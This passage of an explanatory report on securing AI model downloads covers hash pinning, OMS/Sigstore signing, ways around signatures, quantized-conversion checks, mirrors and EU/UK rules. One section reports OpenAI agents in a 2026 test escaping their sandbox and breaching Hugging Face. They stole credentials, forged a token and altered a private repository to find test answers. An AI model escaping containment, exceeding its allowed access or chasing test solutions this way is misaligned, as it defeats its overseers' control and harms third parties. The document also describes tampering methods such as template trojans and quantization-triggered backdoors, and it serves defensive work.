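The pin has to be the full commit hash, because a stranger can create a tag called "v1.0" as easily as Larkfield could. If a model uses remote code, its configuration file can point to Python files in a second repository. Transformers has a separate setting for the version of those files, so they can still change if a programmer pins only the model.

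The main drawback of pinning is that fixes no longer arrive automatically. If Larkfield corrects a fault in its chat template, the pinned program keeps using the faulty one until somebody reviews the new version and updates the pin. The delay also protects users in the same way as waiting before installing a new software package. A user who had pinned the first version of one of Mir2k's models would never have received the harmful template of 26 November, although the trojan would still have been at the end of the file.

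Pinning can also keep a program on an impostor's files, so its value depends on how well somebody checked the files before setting the pin. A programmer who pinned Open-OSS/privacy-filter would have received the attacker's files every time. If OpenAI had later obtained that name and uploaded the real model there, the program would have rejected it.

### Getting the hash from somewhere else

A pinned download still relies on the hub to send the right files, because Hugging Face looks up which files belong to the requested commit and its usual download function does not recompute the commit hash from the files that arrive. The hub's website shows a hash for each large file, but someone who can replace a file on the hub's servers may be able to replace the displayed hash too. Protection against a breached hub therefore requires a hash from another source, such as the publisher's own website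 or the team's record of an earlier download.

Hashing a model file during the download adds almost no time. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, timed this with a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model. The download took 37 minutes with or without hashing. Teams that find verification too slow may be hashing the file after the download instead. That requires reading the file again, which raised the total to 57 minutes in this test.

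### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal servers. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the attack began when a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. From there, the agents collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend.

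The agents ran on OpenAI's models. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it was testing the models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The agents escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might host solutions to their test tasks.

Several of the things they obtained could have helped someone substitute models:

- An agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could change files on the hub.
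- Agents ran code on 41 production machines and gained administrator-level access to one cluster.
- One used a token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material to download a private file from a user's account.
- Agents changed a private repository of Hugging Face's source code and proposed merging the change. The proposal closed without reaching the live service.

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or apps, and verified that its published software packages were clean. It published a more detailed timeline on 27 July. According to a summary by the security company Elastic, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and the only customer content they accessed was solutions to security tests in five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the campaign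 and its description of the datasets. OpenAI says its agents also took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, code repositories and messaging platform.

The public models were probably untouched, since the agents were looking for test answers and had no reason to spread malware. But users without their own records had to take Hugging Face's word for it. A team that had saved the hashes of its models before 9 July could download the files again and check them against those hashes. Checking them against the hashes shown on the hub would have proved much less, because the hub's own integrity was in doubt.

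### How a publisher signs a model

A publisher can post the hashes of its model files on its own website, but an attacker who breaks into the site can change them. If the publisher signs the list of hashes, users can check it wherever they got it, as long as they know who should have signed it.

The usual format for models is OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it in June 2025 on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. It works with several kinds of key. Its default method uses Sigstore, a free service for signing software. If Larkfield signs Heron-7B this way, the process has six steps:

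1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
2. It writes a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. A Larkfield employee or an automated release process logs in through a provider such as Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate that connects a signing key to that identity.
4. The program signs the whole list with the key.
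5. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones.
6. Larkfield publishes the signature file next to the model.

One signature covers the whole list of file hashes because separate signatures would let an attacker combine correctly signed files from different versions. A signed list also lets users check only the files they need, for example when a repository offers the same weights in several formats.

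The user's program then checks the signature, the certificate and the proof that the signing is in the log. It also checks that the signer matches the identity the user specified, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list. The check fails if a file has changed.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation of the main OMS program, explains that users have to specify the expected signer's identity themselves because verification has no sensible default. An attacker can sign a fake model with an ordinary Google account, and the signature will be valid. Users must therefore know before verifying which identity Larkfield uses, and must learn it from a source other than the download.

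The certificate in step 3 is valid only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Publishers therefore don't have to look after a permanent key, which many do badly. In 2023, roughly a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central, the Java registry, were invalid. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) traced over 99% of these failures to problems with public keys, such as expired or missing ones.

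The public log helps Larkfield notice misuse, such as an insider signing a model in the company's name. Anyone can see the entry, but someone at Larkfield has to monitor the log.

### Ways around a signature

An attacker who controls the storage can alter a model and delete its signature file. A program that treats a missing signature as a minor problem will then load the altered model, so Kliukovkin recommends refusing to start if verification fails for any reason. An attacker can then stop a service from starting by deleting the signature, but this is usually better than running the attacker's files.

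The attacker can also serve an old model with a valid signature, or substitute a different model that Larkfield signed. For example, Larkfield's signature on Heron-7B version 1 stays valid even if version 1 had a dangerous fault that version 2 fixed. To prevent both attacks, the user has to specify the expected model and version as well as the signer.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes this as common practice and notes that it leaves templates and settings unprotected. An attacker could add secret instructions to the chat template without invalidating the signature. Signing and checking the entire release prevents this.

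A signer's identity can depend on an account name that its owner has abandoned. When an automated process on GitHub signs a model, Sigstore identifies the process by a web address that contains the GitHub account's name. If Larkfield gave up that account and a stranger registered it, the stranger could in principle recreate the process at the same address and sign as Larkfield. Users who had saved an old model's hashes would still be safe when downloading that model, but a new release from the stranger would pass the identity check.

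Even when the signer is honest, a signature can reveal only changes made after signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the model between training and publication. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious hub altering a model holds only for users who verify the signature against the right identity. Few models on Hugging Face have a signature that users can verify.

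### Who signs models and who checks

The available Hugging Face figures are for signed commits, an older method in which a publisher signs changes to a repository with a personal key. In their 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). Only two verified organisations had used them.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* reports a larger count for all of 2023, in which about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits on Hugging Face were signed and the hub marked only 296 of those as valid. The researchers could not find out what was wrong with the rest because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them. Users therefore have to rely on the hub's own label, which is of little help if the hub itself cannot be trusted.

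These figures are three years old, and the share may have grown. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits in public software projects. GitHub probably added many of those signatures automatically when someone edited a file on its website. Maven Central requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had them in 2023, so publishers evidently sign when a registry requires it.

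Nvidia has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The signature on the catalogue's version of Meta's Llama 3.1 confirms that the files came from Nvidia, not that Meta made them. Nvidia tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from NGC. Someone who broke into NGC might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, so it is safer to save the certificate in advance and check whether it changes.

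Google tested a more convenient system on Kaggle, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). The hub signs each model automatically during upload, using the publisher's hub account as the identity. It also checks the signature and displays the result. Publishers have nothing extra to do, which would probably get far more models signed. However, the fake account facebook-llama would also have received a valid signature under its own name, so OpenSSF overstates the benefit when it says users no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or a fake account.

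Automatic signing also lets an attacker who has stolen a publisher's account produce valid signatures in the publisher's name. A breach of the hub could be worse, because the hub vouches for every publisher's identity. The forged token in the July intrusion shows that attackers can obtain the secrets a hub uses for such purposes. The public log would still record false signatures, but users might already have downloaded the models by then.

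No major hub or loading library seems to reject unsigned models by default. In July 2026, Kliukovkin said that checking OMS signatures when a model starts was still a manual task. Red Hat distributes a tool that checks them on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, but administrators have to mark each program they want it to check. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe, a popular program for running models on Kubernetes, and the proposal was still under review.

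The OMS program's developers label it "alpha". Version 1.1.1, released on 10 October 2025, was still the latest in May 2026. Hardly anyone signs models on Hugging Face, but Nvidia, which will own the hub if it completes its purchase, signs all of its own.

### Signed originals and unsigned conversions

Larkfield's signature on Heron-7B does not cover a volunteer's GGUF conversion of it, because the conversion changes the hash. Most such conversions also quantize the model, storing each weight with fewer bits. The volunteer can sign the new file, but a dishonest volunteer could also put a valid signature on a backdoored file.

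An outsider could check the volunteer's work by repeating the conversion and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe the converted file Q as the result of a process T:

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

The outsider needs all five inputs to get an identical file. W is the full-precision weights, and θ is the recipe, which sets how many bits each table of weights gets. C is the calibration data, used to determine which weights matter most. M is everything else in the file, such as the tokenizer and chat template. E is the environment, including the version of the conversion program and the settings used to build it.

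Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, 198 of which held usable files. None recorded the full environment, partly because GGUF has no field for it, so an outsider could not repeat any of the conversions from the published information alone. An outsider could still have obtained the source weights and calibration data for 148 of the 198.

The researchers tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models. They had to work out only one setting of the conversion program and, for some models, the exact recipe. Seven of the eight rebuilt files then matched the published ones bit for bit on ordinary PC processors. The researchers also found a setting that gave the same result on every system they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by a standard measure. If volunteers used this setting and published their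 recipes, anyone could check their conversions.

An approximate match does not rule out tampering. Differences between computers change some weights harmlessly, and in the researchers' tests an attacker could hide changes to about 0.2% of the weights among these differences. Their statistical check also failed to detect a more targeted change. Even an exact match does not show that the original model is safe. Attackers can design full-precision weights that behave well until someone quantizes them, so a correct conversion would produce the harmful model.

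### Which check stops which attack

The entries below assume that the user makes each check correctly, and that hashes and identities come from outside the hub.

| Attack | Pinning | Publisher's hash | Signature | Content scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | No, it locks in the impostor's files | Yes | Yes, if the user specified the real publisher | Only if the scanner recognises the harmful part |
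| Abandoned name | Yes, if the pin is older than the takeover | Yes | Yes, unless the signer's identity was abandoned too | Only if the scanner recognises the harmful part |
| Stolen publisher account | Yes for versions already pinned, no for new ones | Yes, if the thief cannot change the list | Yes, if signing needs something the thief lacks | Only if the scanner recognises the harmful part |
| Breached hub | Not reliably, because the hub chooses which files to send | Yes | Yes, unless the hub vouches for the signer | The hub's own results may be false, so the user has to scan |
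| Dishonest publisher | Only against later changes | No | No, but it records who signed | Sometimes for code, rarely for weights |

A publisher's hash does as well as a signature in most rows of the table, and it needs no special software. But someone has to fetch a new list of hashes for every release and confirm that it is genuine. With a signature, the user needs to learn the publisher's identity only once. For a team that uses three models and updates them twice a year, saved hashes are probably enough.

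A signature also makes it harder for a dishonest publisher to deny having released a model, although a criminal can sign with a throwaway account.

### Private mirrors and inventories

A company can keep approved models on a private mirror, a store that its own programs use instead of repeatedly downloading from a public hub. Once the company has copied and checked Heron-7B, nobody can change that copy by taking over Larkfield's name, stealing its account or breaking into Hugging Face. The copy also remains available if Larkfield deletes the original.

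A mirror that automatically fetches any requested model gives much less protection than one where a person or a strict rule controls what goes in. If an employee requests a model under an abandoned name that a stranger has taken over, the automatic mirror downloads the stranger's files and then serves them to everyone else who requests that model.

Mirrors can be attacked too. During the July tests, one of OpenAI's models got an internal mirror to store an attacker-controlled container image under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no sign that any other program ran the image. A program that requested the image by its hash and checked the download against that hash would have detected the substitution. For the same reason, the company should record each model's hash when it approves the model and check it again just before loading.

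Keeping local copies also lets companies start models faster. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that already held a 140-gigabyte model as a container image was ready in under 12 seconds, while downloading the model again from ordinary storage took almost 41 minutes. The first start from an image took longer, about 76 minutes, because the server had to write the data twice. Kubernetes can also request such images by hash.

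Private copies of a model remain in use after a hub withdraws it, so the company also needs an inventory of its models. A useful entry records the model's full name, the commit hash, the hashes of the files, the parent model, the person who approved it and the programs that load it. A security team that reads about a malicious model can then find every affected machine with one search.

File hashes identify exact copies even if an employee has renamed them, and the parent field helps find versions that someone has trained further. Security programs can read the machine learning version of CycloneDX, a common format for software inventories.

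### Official guidance and law

The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, comes closest to recommending the checks in the table. Under the code, developers should publish hashes of the model components they release so that others can verify them, and organisations that use a poorly documented or poorly secured model should justify the choice. In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with partners abroad, issued non-binding guidance recommending hashes and digital signatures for the data used to train and run AI systems.

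The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its main duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers will have to take care that third-party components, including open-source ones, do not make their products insecure. They will also have to keep a machine-readable inventory of at least the components they use directly. Since September 2026 they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

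The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to resist tampering with their training data and with the pre-trained models they build on. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Neither EU law requires companies to pin versions or verify signatures, so each company has to decide which checks amount to reasonable care. It is also unclear how far the inventory duty in the Cyber Resilience Act extends to models. The Act defines software as computer code, which clearly includes a model's Python files and probably its chat template. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so a manufacturer could argue that it does not have to list the file.
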